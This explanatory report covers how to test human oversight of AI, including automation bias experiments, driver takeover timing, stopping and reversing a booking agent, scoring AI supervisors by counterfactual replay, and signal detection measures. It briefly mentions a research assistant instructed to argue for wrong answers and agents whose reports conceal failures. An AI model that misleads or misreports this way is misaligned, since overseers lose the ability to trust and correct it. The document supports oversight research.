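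*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect with conversational AI. Participants first answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant and could change their answers. The researchers instructed the assistant to argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never. Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation followed helpful assistants 67% of the time and unhelpful ones 21%. Without that feedback, they followed the helpful assistant 38% of the time and the one that was always wrong 48%. The researchers treat the two assistants in the no-feedback condition as equally persuasive.

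With feedback, people rejected most of the advice from an assistant that kept misleading them, so oversight largely worked. But participants were also vulnerable to an assistant with a good record. In the first experiment, 24 people each had four conversations with an accurate assistant, which then argued for a wrong answer in the fifth. Their confidence moved an estimated 46 points towards the wrong answer, about as far as accurate assistants moved participants overall. The fifth question was the one each person had felt least sure about, so they had little knowledge of their own to set against the assistant's argument.

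Most clinicians work without such feedback. If they sign a note that includes an examination the scribe invented, they may never hear about it, and the absence of complaints looks like proof that the scribe is accurate. *Human Oversight Done Right* (Walter, 2023) recommends giving decision-makers feedback on their past decisions. Testers can give this feedback on planted failures because they know the answers, but only after the measurement is over, unless staff will receive the same feedback in daily work.

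### An experiment in which oversight helped

In child protection, screening staff decide which reports of suspected abuse or neglect to investigate. *Better Together?* (2025) describes a field experiment in which some of these experts received help from an algorithm. They made more efficient and more equitable decisions than experts without it. The experts also reduced disparities in investigations by race, ethnicity, gender and socioeconomic status, compared with what the researchers calculated would have happened if the algorithm had decided alone.

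The screeners differed from the nursing students in several ways that probably helped. They were doing their own job with real families, and the reports they read presumably contained details the algorithm did not use. The children's welfare also gave them a reason to read those details.

However, the child-protection researchers looked at the overall pattern of decisions, including all the cases in which the algorithm was right or slightly wrong, whereas Morey and colleagues singled out the cases in which it was most misleading. Screeners might improve the overall pattern and still accept a badly wrong score for one child. The algorithm also never decided alone for any real group of families, so that part of the comparison depends on the researchers' calculation. The child-protection experiment is good evidence that expert discretion can add something to an algorithm, but the hospital would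 still need planted failures to find out what its clinicians miss.

### Ways to improve detection

Explanations are the most popular remedy, but they lowered performance in the experiment by Biermann and colleagues, and the highlighted data did little to help the nurses. An explanation of how an algorithm works does not show an overseer whether a particular output is wrong. Linking each sentence of a note to the moment in the recording that supports it might help more, because the clinician could check the sentence against the recording rather than the AI's own account. The hospital can test this by giving half its clinicians the links.

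Asking people for their own judgement before they see the AI's answer should stop that answer from shaping their first impression. All the participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues did this, and even rated their confidence, yet without feedback an assistant that was always wrong still persuaded them about half the time. Recording a first answer is therefore not enough protection against a persuasive argument, though it may still help, since the experiments had no group that skipped this step for comparison. With a scribe, clinicians would have to write the note themselves to give an independent judgement, which removes the reason for having a scribe. It would be less work for them to enter the drug and dose before the draft opens, so that the software can flag any difference.

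The first answer is useful in any case, because it lets testers tell a participant who never knew the right answer from one who knew it and gave it up after seeing the AI's. More medical training may help the participant who never knew, but the other needs a reason, or permission, to trust their own judgement.

Warning people that an AI can make mistakes has a modest effect. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants who were warned later reported having noticed errors, compared with 81.6% of those who were not. The two groups' estimates of how often the AI was wrong (24.4% and 20.5%) did not differ significantly. These figures rely on participants' recollections, and people who notice errors may not correct them. Testers should still leave such warnings out of their instructions unless staff will also see them at work.

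Training on examples of failure is a more demanding version of the same idea. Megalokonomou argues that people need to see exactly how and when their judgement is likely to be wrong, and that telling them AI can make mistakes is not enough. Her team is still developing its training for teachers, so there are no results yet. A fair test would train one group of clinicians on notes with errors such as invented examinations and halved doses, leave another group untrained, and then give both groups notes that include some kinds of error the training did not cover. It should also measure false alarms, in case the training has only made clinicians suspicious of every note.

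### Knowing that it is a test

Participants in a sandbox know that someone is watching. They may read more carefully than usual because they don't want to look careless, or less carefully because no patient can come to harm. Jones and colleagues told participants in the consent form that the study involved some deception, but false advice still persuaded many of them, so testers can't assume that awareness always makes people cautious.

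Money can supply some of the missing stakes. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), researchers told online participants that an AI system would imitate how they checked answers. If this raised the system's accuracy by at least 10 percentage points, the researchers promised to add them to a pool of people they hoped to invite to more exclusive studies. They also promised one group £6 and the other group news of the success. But a bonus is a weak substitute for the fear of harming a patient, and it may reward checking more than the hospital does.

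A more direct approach is to compare behaviour in the test with behaviour at work. If the hospital's logs show that clinicians normally spend 40 seconds on a note and replay one call in 50, but in the sandbox they spend two minutes and replay one in five, the measured detection rate is probably too high. Repeating the test with less time per note would show how much the rate depends on the extra care. The hospital can also tell staff that planted notes will appear sometime over several months, much as airport screeners know that artificial threats may appear in any bag. Staff then consent to the test without knowing when it will take place.

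### Students, professionals and developers at work

The nursing students were convenient to recruit because their enrolment was tied to a course activity. Rayo points out that they are among the people companies build such systems for, and the analysis accounted for differences in clinical experience. But 12 licensed nurses are too few to show reliably whether experienced nurses would better resist a misleading prediction. Jones and colleagues recruited undergraduates for their first experiment. The questions were so hard that students in an earlier trial answered only 47% correctly, about the same as guessing, whereas a clinician who remembers the call starts with a considerable advantage.

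Professionals may do no better than students in these tests. Dell'Acqua's experienced recruiters are one reason to doubt that they will, and the Ohio State researchers say that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes. Students are more useful for comparing two screens or two kinds of warning before the hospital takes doctors away from patients. The hospital should base its decision on the detection rate of the people who will sign the notes.

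Even when the people in a test are professionals, the laboratory task may be unlike their work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, point out that most experiments on oversight use artificial checking tasks. They interviewed 17 experienced developers who use software agents and found that reviewing finished work was only one of four ways they oversaw the agents. The developers also set limits before giving the agent a task, planned the work with it and watched it as it ran. This list is a starting point, because 12 of the 17 work at Microsoft, as the researchers do, and interviews only show what people say they do.

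An experiment in which a developer receives a finished program leaves out the other three activities. It may underestimate someone who prevents most failures by denying the agent access to important files. It may also overestimate someone who reviews code well when a researcher asks but at work assumes that code is correct once it passes an automatic check. Dhanorkar and colleagues found this shortcut among the developers they studied. A test of agent oversight should therefore begin when the overseer receives the task. The overseer can then choose the agent's permissions, question its plan and decide when to check on it, and the testers can plant a failure at each stage.

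## Testing whether people can stop, take over and repair

An overseer who has noticed a failure still has to stop it from doing harm. Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to rebook patients when a clinic closes at short notice, and a clerk sees that it is booking children into an adult clinic. While the clerk works out what has gone wrong, the agent keeps booking, and families start to receive text messages with the wrong details. Gaube and colleagues treat intervention as depending on both understanding and control. The clerk may have neither if the screen shows only completed bookings and only the IT department can stop the agent. A test that ended when the clerk noticed the error would miss both problems.

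### The time available

To time an intervention, testers add the system's own response to the overseer's steps and count the repair as recovery. The total has to be shorter than the time before the harm becomes irreversible:

noticing + deciding + acting + system response + recovery < time to irreversible harm

Suppose the agent completes one booking every 5 seconds. The clerk needs 30 seconds to notice the first wrong booking, 15 to decide what to do and 5 to stop the agent. Even if the agent then halts immediately, it will have completed 10 more bookings in those 50 seconds.

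If all 11 bookings are wrong and the clerk needs two minutes to correct them, the total is 170 seconds. A hospital that holds every text message for three minutes before sending it would narrowly avoid the harm. If the agent finishes a 20-second batch before it obeys the stop command, the total rises to at least 190 seconds and the first wrong message goes out.

The calculation also shows which improvements are worth making. Halving the time to press the stop button saves half a booking, whereas halving the time to notice saves three. Holding the messages for ten minutes might help more than either. No reaction is fast enough for actions with immediate and permanent effects, such as some payments, so someone has to approve them beforehand. But people who approve one step after another stop checking carefully, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue.

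Testers should time each part of an attempt but judge the result by the share of attempts that finish within the time limit. Many attempts could exceed a 180-second limit even if the average is 170 seconds.

### Takeovers in driving simulators

Researchers have closely studied the timing of interventions in cars that drive themselves until they meet a situation they cannot handle, then issue a takeover request to the driver. Takeover time usually runs from this request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. The time budget runs from the request until the automation reaches its limit, such as a blocked lane.

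In *Take over!* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues put 32 BMW employees in a simulator, told them the automation was flawless and gave them a distracting task on a screen. The car in front then swerved to reveal a crash as the drivers received a request to take over. Half had 5 seconds before they would hit the crashed cars and half had 7. Among the 28 drivers with usable results, those with 5 seconds braked after 2.06 seconds on average and steered after 2.27, compared with 3.10 and 3.65 for those with 7 seconds.

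The faster reactions were not better. In the 5-second group, three drivers stopped completely without need or swerved onto the hard shoulder. In both groups, most drivers did not look over their shoulder before changing lanes, so some might have hit a car in their blind spot. Compared with drivers who had been driving manually, peak acceleration, a measure of how hard they braked or swerved, was more than twice as high in the 5-second condition and about three times as high in the 7-second condition. It did not differ significantly between the two automated groups. The experiment is therefore better evidence that drivers handle the car badly after automation than that two more seconds solve the problem.

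Drivers also need time to settle after they take over. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus, 2024) analysed 704 simulated takeovers by 58 drivers who had been playing a puzzle game on a phone. Steering steadied about 8 seconds after the takeover, and speed after 8 to 10 seconds. These figures may be too low, because the researchers called a measure stable when it no longer differed from later readings, and the last reading began only 12 seconds after the takeover. The researchers cite another study in which, for over five minutes, about a quarter of drivers spent more than 10 seconds of each minute out of their lane.

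*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) cites an analysis of 520 takeover results that averaged 2.72 seconds overall. Adding the 8 seconds that steering took to settle gives nearly 11 seconds, but many experiments allow 7 seconds. The sum is rough because it combines different studies.

Averages also hide a wide range of take-over times. The 520 results were averages for groups of drivers, and they ran from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, asked 26 drivers to resume control without time pressure. Drivers who had been reading a newspaper were slower and varied more than those who had been monitoring the car. Individual times ran from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, according to The Irish Times' *Slow ‘takeover time’ a potential hazard in driverless cars, tests show*. Zhang, de Winter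 and colleagues (2019) analysed 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* and point out that the risk of a collision depends on the extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep.

Liang and colleagues found that drivers take over from an automated vehicle better when they have some time to spare, but worse when the request comes unnecessarily early, partly because they may mistake it for a false alarm. They propose predicting each driver's takeover time and adding a buffer. In the studies they compared, the recommended warning times left an average buffer of 6 seconds on top of a takeover time of 2.65 seconds.

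Some takeover requests come too late for any driver to respond in time. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests of two real cars in situations that made them drift out of their lane. In one car, the driver had an average of 0.56 seconds between the request and leaving the lane. In the other, the driver had 0.47 seconds.

### What transfers to office software and AI agents

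The driving times themselves do not apply to overseeing an agent. The cars in these experiments alerted the driver when they needed help, whereas an agent can fail silently. A driver can look up and see the road, but the clerk has to reconstruct dozens of bookings from a log. Mitchell and colleagues note that agents produce intermediate steps faster than people can meaningfully review them, so the clerk may need minutes where a driver needs seconds. But the clerk can often pause the agent before understanding the problem, which is harder for a driver to do in traffic. A test should allow this and time the pause separately from the repair.

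The findings about people are more likely to transfer. In the studies that Zhang and colleagues analysed, drivers responded about a second faster the second time they took over, and about half a second faster when they could anticipate the request. The first planted failure in a session is therefore the best guide to how quickly people react to a surprise, because reaction times to later ones partly reflect practice. Drivers holding a device took 1.33 seconds longer, so testers should make some failures occur while the clerk is on the telephone. Drivers also had unsteady control after a takeover, and a hurried clerk may introduce new errors, so testers have reason to keep measuring after the agent has stopped.

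*PADA-AD Test* describes a simulator study whose method testers can also borrow. The road disappeared from the screen until the takeover request, so that every driver started with no knowledge of the traffic. An office test could hide the agent's work until an alert appears. Everyone would then start with the same knowledge, but the test wouldn't show whether people notice a problem without an alert, so testers would need other trials for silent failures.

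### Stopping the agent in a safe state

A stop control should halt everything the agent has started. Testers can have participants press it when the agent is idle, when it is halfway through a booking, and when it is waiting for another system. They measure the time from the press to the agent's last effect anywhere in the sandbox, because a scheduled job may keep sending messages after the chat window stops updating. They should also check that the agent does not resume when someone reopens the program, and that the control still works when the main screen has frozen. Participants should use their ordinary accounts, since a clerk working at night cannot use a button that only an administrator can press.

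Halting an agent stops it from acting but doesn't always leave its work in a safe state, meaning one that will cause no further harm if nobody touches it for a while. Suppose a clerk stops an agent after it has cancelled 40 old appointments but made only 25 new ones. Fifteen patients now have no appointment and may not know it.

Stopping can also be unsafe in cars. In the simulator used for *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, the car gave drivers, some of whom had been allowed to sleep, 30 seconds to take over. Warning tones became more insistent until the time ran out, and then the car stopped. That might be safe on an empty road, but it could cause a collision in a motorway lane.

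Testers should therefore define the safe state for each task before the session. For the booking agent, the safe state could be that every patient has either the old appointment or a confirmed new one, and that no unsent message contains wrong details. Testers then stop the agent at many points and compare the resulting state with that definition. If stopping halfway often leaves patients without appointments, the designers could make the agent book each new appointment before cancelling the old one, or have the stop control undo unfinished changes.

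### Reversal, handover and manual work

To test reversal, the designers first list what the agent can do and what it would take to undo each action. The clerk can restore a changed booking but cannot unsend a message that a patient has read, so the repair for a wrong message is a correction that reaches the patient. Participants then review a set of completed actions, some right and some wrong, and try to undo the wrong ones. Because the sandbox has a saved state from before the failure, testers can check whether all the errors are gone and everything correct is still there. An undo command that restores the whole calendar would pass the first check but could fail the second by erasing an urgent appointment that a colleague had just added.

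Handover to another person needs its own trials. A second clerk takes over halfway through a task with a planted failure, as at a change of shift. Before acting, the clerk states what the agent has completed, what is still waiting and what is wrong. Testers compare these answers with the log and time the first correct action. They should give some clerks the agent's own summary and others a colleague's note. Mitchell and colleagues warn that agents can produce reports that conceal failures. A clerk who relies on the agent's summary may therefore take over a problem without knowing it exists. Some trials should also start with the intended person not answering the telephone.

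Finally, testers can switch the agent off for several hours and have staff do the work by hand. If the agent normally handles 60 bookings an hour and two clerks can manage 10 each, a four-hour shutdown leaves 160 bookings undone. The hospital then needs more staff on call or a rule for which patients come first. It also needs to know whether the clerks can find the appointment rules, particularly if they are written only in the agent's instructions. If a hospital has not tried this, its staff may hesitate to stop the agent when they should, because nobody knows how the clinic would cope.

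### Replaying a failure with one action changed

An intervention may not have caused the success that followed it, because the agent might have recovered without help. Testers can check this with counterfactual replay. They restore a saved run to the moment before an action, substitute a different action and let the run continue. They then compare the result with continuations in which the agent takes its original action.

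*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), released in October, used this method to score AI models that supervise other AI models. The supervised agents did back-office work for a simulated online retailer, such as working out refunds for late deliveries, and a program checked the final state exactly. The researchers reran every recorded action up to the chosen point and confirmed that each response matched the original. They then replaced one action and let the same agent continue five times. As a placebo, they also let it continue five times from the original action. The score, called causal repair, is the success rate after the replacement minus the success rate after the placebo.

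In one example, an agent issued refunds correctly but failed to send the customer an acceptable email. After the email was replaced, all five continuations succeeded, compared with one of five for the placebo, so the repair scored +80 percentage points. Another model changed a refund one step earlier, and none of the five continuations succeeded, compared with three of five with the original refund, so that intervention scored −60. The placebo also matters because runs can succeed without a useful intervention. When the researchers restarted runs from random steps without changing anything, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded.

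The study used 62 failures that recurred when agents repeated the task. In the first part, 13 models saw each complete run, knew that it had failed and chose one action to replace. The highest score was 51.3 points (95% confidence interval 40 to 63), and no two models differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. In the second part, five models watched the runs as they unfolded. Before each refund, cancellation, email, stock change or final sign-off, they could let the action proceed or replace it, but could intervene only once. They also watched 25 runs that would have succeeded, without knowing which these were.

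The net score is the average causal repair over all 87 runs, after a deduction of 5 points for every intervention:

| AI supervisor | Failing runs with an intervention | Gain on failing runs (points) | Good runs interrupted | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | 45.5 | 2 of 25 | 29.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | 43.5 | 3 of 25 | 27.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | 35.5 | 1 of 25 | 21.7 |
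| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | 32.9 | 8 of 25 | 19.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | 30.6 | 3 of 25 | 18.1 |

The supervisors intervened in almost every failing run but raised the success rate by less than half. Counting only interventions would have made all five look nearly perfect. GPT-6.1 Sol did 14.5 points better when it saw the failures afterwards than when it watched the same failures live. During live runs, it tended to step in early and make the agent read a document, but the agent could still repeat its mistake. Only one of the four models tested in both roles showed a significant gap, so the result is a reason to test live oversight separately, but it doesn't prove that live oversight and later review are generally different skills.

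The penalty for disrupting good runs had little effect here. Interruptions did no measurable damage to the runs that would have succeeded, since the agents usually finished the task anyway. GPT-6 Luna lost 40 points in total for its eight false alarms, less than half a point per run. But 71% of the runs in this test were heading for failure. If only 1 run in 100 failed and Luna interrupted good runs at the same rate, it would lose about 158 points per 100 runs to false alarms and gain about 28 from repairs. The researchers chose the 5-point penalty for each false alarm, and a hospital would have to work out how much an interruption burdens its staff and patients.

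### What a study with people would need

All the supervisors in ReplayRCA were AI models, so its results do not show how well people would intervene. The simulation also paused until each supervisor answered, so none of them faced the time limit that a clerk would. Each model made 746 to 964 decisions, which would take a person about six to eight hours at 30 seconds per decision.

A study with people would have to let the agent keep working while the people think. It would need far more good runs than bad ones, with both from the same agents. In ReplayRCA, all the failures came from three weaker agents and most of the good runs came from a stronger one. Canale and Soulis found no sign that the supervisors exploited this, but people might learn to recognise an agent's style.

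Repeating the continuations is harder with people. If each participant intervenes once and then leaves, testers can run the agent five times from that person's choice and run the placebo the same way. This measures the value of that single action. At work, though, the clerk would stay, see the result and correct it again if necessary. To measure that whole process, testers need a different person for each continuation, because someone who has already seen the failure knows where to look. They also need a second group that watches the same runs but cannot intervene, to show how often the agent recovers without help.

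Canale and Soulis estimate that their test would need about 84 failures to distinguish two models that differ by 10 points. People also differ in experience and attention, so comparing two stop controls or two handover procedures would require many participants as well as many failures.

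## Scoring detection, correction and remaining risk

A clinician who objects to a note in the sandbox may be right or wrong, and so may one who signs it. Testers therefore begin with four counts:

| | The overseer objects | The overseer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's output is wrong | Hit | Miss |
| The AI's output is right | False alarm | Correct acceptance |

The detection rate, h, is hits divided by wrong outputs, and the false alarm rate, f, is false alarms divided by right outputs. Psychologists analyse the two together using signal detection theory, which they first used to study the limits of the senses. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who oversee AI.

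### Telling errors apart and being ready to object

The theory assumes that each note arouses some degree of suspicion in the clinician, who objects when that suspicion passes a threshold. Faulty notes arouse more suspicion on average, but some look fine, and some sound notes look odd. If clinicians lower their threshold, they will catch more errors but also object to more sound notes, and they will be no better at telling faulty notes from sound ones.

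Two measures separate the ability to tell errors apart from the readiness to object:

d′ = z(h) − z(f)

c = −½[z(h) + z(f)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Sensitivity, d′, is how much more suspicion faulty notes arouse than sound ones on average, measured in standard deviations. It is 0 for someone who is guessing. The threshold, c, is positive for someone reluctant to object and negative for someone who objects readily.

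*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) provides both rates for human overseers. It describes an AI system that grades teaching videos from 1 to 5 on points such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve experts with teaching experience graded 12 videos themselves and then saw the AI's scores, which included 26 usable planted errors of at least two points. They objected to 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct scores. This gives a d′ of about 1.13 and a c of about 0.72, so the experts had some ability to recognise bad scores but were reluctant to object.

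With the same d′ and a neutral threshold (c = 0), they would have caught about 71% of the errors and objected to 29% of the correct scores. In 1,000 scores with 20 errors, they would catch about 14 errors instead of 9, but question 280 correct scores instead of 98. They would make about 33 more needless objections for each extra error caught.

The same calculation can show whether training works. Suppose clinicians catch 44% of errors before a course and 71% after it. If their false alarm rate has risen from 10% to 29%, the course has only made them more suspicious. If the false alarm rate is still 10%, d′ has risen to about 1.8 and they are better at recognising errors.

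*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading a detection rate can be without a false alarm rate. The overseers in this study were five language models, not people. They checked restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the customer's requirements, and they could always see a review that exposed the problem. Together they rejected at least 99.3% of the bad recommendations. But when the recommendations came with increasingly detailed accounts of how another AI had supposedly checked them, one model's false alarm rate rose from 58% to 96%. Its excellent detection rate alone would not have revealed that it was rejecting almost everything.

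Chen and colleagues also recorded whether the overseer gave the right reason, which it did in 98% of the hits. Testers should record people's reasons too, because a clinician might reject a note with a halved dose because they dislike the wording, without noticing the dosing error.

Asking people how sure they are provides more information than asking for a yes or no. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) used a seven-point scale, from "absolutely certain" that two photographs showed different people to "absolutely certain" that they showed the same person, so they could calculate the rates at six thresholds from one set of answers. They count accepting a true match as a hit, which reverses the sign of c but leaves d′ unchanged, so anyone comparing studies should check the definitions.

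Ratings also give the chance that a randomly chosen wrong output arouses more suspicion than a randomly chosen right one, a measure that does not depend on a single threshold. In the EduPanel study it was 77%, close to the 79% that the bell-curve theory predicts from the experts' two rates.

The formulas give no finite value when someone catches every error, because z(100%) is infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of errors caught and 1 to the total number of errors, so 10 out of 10 becomes 10.5 out of 11, or about 95%. *Beyond Accuracy* uses a correction of this type for both rates. *Mistaking imagination for reality*, a study of perception, makes a similar adjustment only when a rate is extreme. With ten errors per person, the choice of correction can noticeably change d′, so testers should choose it before they see the results.

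### The errors left after oversight

A hospital ultimately needs to know how many wrong notes enter the record. Let e be the AI's error rate and r the correction rate. The overseer notices and repairs a share hr of the wrong outputs, leaving e(1 − hr). They also object to a share f of the right outputs, which make up 1 − e of the total. If w is the share of those false alarms that turn a correct result into a wrong one, the overseer adds (1 − e)fw new errors. The remaining error rate is therefore

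e(1 − hr) + (1 − e)fw

Suppose a scribe makes errors in 2% of notes, and clinicians notice 40% of the faulty notes and correct every one they notice. They also question 5% of the correct notes and spoil one in five of those. In 10,000 notes, the scribe gets 200 wrong, and the clinicians correct 80 and miss 120. They also raise 490 false alarms and spoil 98 correct notes. The record ends up with 218 wrong notes (2.18%), more than the 200 there would have been if nobody had checked.

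The next table changes the detection and false alarm rates and keeps everything else the same. The AI alone leaves 2% of notes wrong.

| Detection rate | Remaining error, 1% false alarms | Remaining error, 5% false alarms | Remaining error, 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.40% | 2.18% | 3.16% |
| 60% | 1.00% | 1.78% | 2.76% |
| 80% | 0.60% | 1.38% | 2.36% |
| 95% | 0.30% | 1.08% | 2.06% |

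Oversight reduces the number of errors when ehr is greater than (1 − e)fw, that is, when the overseer repairs more outputs than they spoil. In this example, the detection rate must be at least 9.8 times the false alarm rate. With 10% false alarms, even clinicians who catch 95% of the errors spoil slightly more outputs than they repair.

The formula also helps a hospital choose what to improve. If clinicians had to replay the call before changing a note, they might spoil only 5% of the notes they wrongly question, instead of 20%. The remaining error would fall from 2.18% to about 1.45%. To get the same result by improving detection, the hospital would have to raise the rate from 40% to about 77%, which is probably much harder.

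Because h and r appear only as a product, cutting the share of errors noticed by a fifth does as much harm as cutting the share of noticed errors repaired by a fifth. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a related arrangement for American food assistance, in which an AI flags payment errors and people correct them. The simulation starts with 80% detection and 80% correction. When staff reviewed only the flagged cases, lowering either rate to 60% while the other stayed at 80% reduced the product to 48%, and 17 jurisdictions reached the study's target in each case.

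#### Why a better AI needs a new test

When the supplier improves the AI, putting a smaller e into the formula while keeping the measured h and f can give a misleading result. In the example, if the scribe's error rate fell to 0.5% and clinicians still spoiled 1% of sound notes (5% false alarms, a fifth of them harmful), they would add almost twice as many errors as the scribe makes. Checking would then leave the record worse even if they caught every original error.

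In practice the rates would probably change too. People tend to object less often when failures are rare, which lowers both f and h. The errors that remain may also be harder to see. Edakoth and colleagues showed 801 untrained volunteers pairs of photographs of different people that commercial face recognition algorithms had scored as similar. The volunteers were worse at spotting these false matches when the pairs came from stricter security settings, which produce fewer of them. Their performance also varied across the four algorithms, although the algorithms had comparable accuracy.

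The volunteers did not know what the algorithm had decided, so the study measures their ability to compare faces, not their tendency to defer to a machine. Nine of each person's 12 pairs showed different people, a far higher share than a border guard would see. The study is still good evidence against assuming that a detection rate measured with one version of an AI will hold for the next.

### Weighting errors by severity

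The basic formula counts a misspelt street name and a tenfold overdose as one error each. Suppose 180 of the scribe's 200 errors in 10,000 notes are minor and 20 are dangerous, and the hospital considers a dangerous error 100 times as harmful as a minor one. If a minor error counts as 1 point, the total harm without checking is 180 + (20 × 100) = 2,180 points.

Two groups of clinicians could each catch 80 errors and spoil 98 sound notes in minor ways, yet leave very different amounts of harm:

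| | Minor errors caught | Dangerous errors caught | Wrong notes left | Harm left (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 0 | 0 | 200 | 2,180 |
| Group A | 75 | 5 | 218 | 1,703 |
| Group B | 62 | 18 | 218 | 416 |

Both groups leave more wrong notes than the scribe alone, but those notes do less harm in total. Group B removes 81% of the harm and Group A only 22%, although they detect errors at the same rate. Group A would leave more harm than no checking if just five of the 98 spoiled notes contained a dangerous new error, such as a correct dose changed to a wrong one.

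The number 100 is a judgement, and a hospital could reach almost any conclusion by choosing it after the test. The hospital should set the weights in advance, check whether higher or lower ones would change the decision, and publish the unweighted counts for each level of severity.

### How many trials a test needs

Clinicians who catch every planted error in a short test may have been lucky. If their true detection rate were 95%, they would have about a 4.8% chance (0.95⁵⁹) of catching 59 errors in a row, and a lower rate would make this even less likely. Zero misses in 59 independent trials therefore support a detection rate of at least 95%, at 95% confidence. Supporting a rate of at least 99% at the same confidence takes 299 trials without a miss.

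With one miss allowed, testers need more trials, 93 in all, to support a detection rate of 95%. They need that many for each type of error the hospital wants to make a claim about. If only ten of the 59 errors were dangerous, even a perfect score on those ten would support a detection rate of only about 74% for dangerous errors.

These calculations assume independent trials. Ten errors shown to one clinician are less informative than ten errors shown to ten clinicians, because a careful person may catch all ten and a careless person may miss most of them. A common approximation for the effective number of trials is

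n/[1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here n is the total number of trials and m is the number per person. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is 0 if one person's results are no more alike than those of different people, and 1 if each person catches either everything or nothing. Six clinicians who each see ten errors produce 60 trials. If ρ is 0.2, those trials give about as much information as 21 independent ones, and a perfect score supports a detection rate of at least 87% instead of at least 95%.

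However many notes the same six people read, they cannot provide the equivalent of more than 6/0.2 = 30 independent trials, so the hospital has to recruit more clinicians. It also has to estimate ρ from a pilot or an earlier study, because a test in which nobody misses anything cannot show how much people differ.

#### An interval for the coding study

In the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants resolved 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. If the 71 tasks were independent, a standard 95% interval would run from about 29% to 51%. The figure estimates hr rather than h because it excludes defects that participants recognised but failed to fix. The researchers published no false alarm rate for the tasks with correct code, so nobody can calculate d′ or the remaining error.

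The 71 tasks came from 36 people, but they are worth about 68 independent tasks. Sixteen people resolved one defect and missed the other, and the totals imply that six resolved both and 13 resolved neither. This split is very close to what chance would produce, and it gives a ρ of about 0.05.

The repeated defects matter much more, because there were only six, each used about 12 times, and some were far harder than others. Applying the same formula to defects instead of people gives a ρ of roughly 0.14 and an effective sample of about 28. For a claim about silent defects in general, the interval widens to about 24% to 58%. This range is rough because six defects are too few to estimate ρ well.

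Testers with complicated data can resample whole groups of trials instead of using the formula. Dong and colleagues drew new sets of videos at random from the original 12, recalculated the result 5,000 times, and obtained an interval of 74% to 80% around their 77%. This interval accounts for differences between videos, but not for the chance that 12 other experts would have done better or worse. Similarly, Chen and colleagues analysed 4,551 judgements but treated the 19 tasks as the independent units, because asking a model the same question three times adds little new evidence.

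### Person alone, AI alone and both together

Comparing the remaining error with the AI's own error rate shows whether the overseer helps, but not whether a hospital should use the AI. Suppose an AI scribe alone leaves 2% of notes wrong, and clinicians who check its notes reduce that to 1.4%. If clinicians who write their own notes get only 1% wrong, checking reduces errors but the old method is still more accurate. The hospital might still choose the scribe because it saves time, knowing that about 4 more notes in every 1,000 would be wrong.

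A test should therefore score the person alone, the AI alone, and the two together, on the same cases and with the same answer key. Gaube and colleagues use "synergy" for the most demanding outcome, in which the two together do better than either alone. They distinguish it from error detection, in which the overseer only has to find and override bad outputs. An AI scribe can be worth buying without synergy, but a supplier needs all three results to claim that its product achieves synergy with a doctor.

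When people first judge a case alone and then see the AI's answer, a useful fourth condition is a group that looks at the case again without seeing the AI's answer. In the EduPanel study, the experts' average distance from the reference scores fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI. But they were also looking at each video's scores for a second time, and no group did this without the AI. The researchers acknowledge that they therefore cannot say how much of the improvement came from the AI.

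*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared these conditions across ten datasets, with over 41,000 decisions about matters such as skin cancer, fake videos and rearrest. The results imply that AI advice made people about 5.5 percentage points more accurate when the advice was right and about 5.3 points less accurate when it was wrong. The average effect was positive because the AI was right 77% of the time.

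The researchers also tried an alternative in which a person and the AI judge each case separately and a second person decides if they disagree. On average, this was 4.45 points more accurate than giving people AI advice, but it was 10.4 points more accurate when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. The gains outweighed the losses because the AI was right about three times as often as it was wrong. The advantage would disappear if mistakes did about three times as much harm in cases the AI gets wrong as in cases it gets right. The method needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

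An average can therefore favour the arrangement that handles AI failures worst. Morey and colleagues avoided this in their study of nurses by reporting separate results for the AI's best and worst predictions. In AI Frontiers, they add that the nurses did not reliably recognise whether a prediction was right. In signal detection terms, the nurses had low sensitivity, so telling them to be more suspicious would mostly have made them reject more good predictions.

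A test needs enough cases in each group to report separate results, particularly where the AI fails badly. If a hospital can include only a few such cases, it should report what happened in each one, because a nurse sending one emergency patient home matters even if the overall average has improved.

### Outcomes with no agreed correct answer

All these measures require somebody to know whether the AI was right. The recording shows this for a drug dose, but there may be no such record for fairness. Langer and colleagues point out in their paper on compliance testing that fairness has several definitions that cannot all be satisfied at once.

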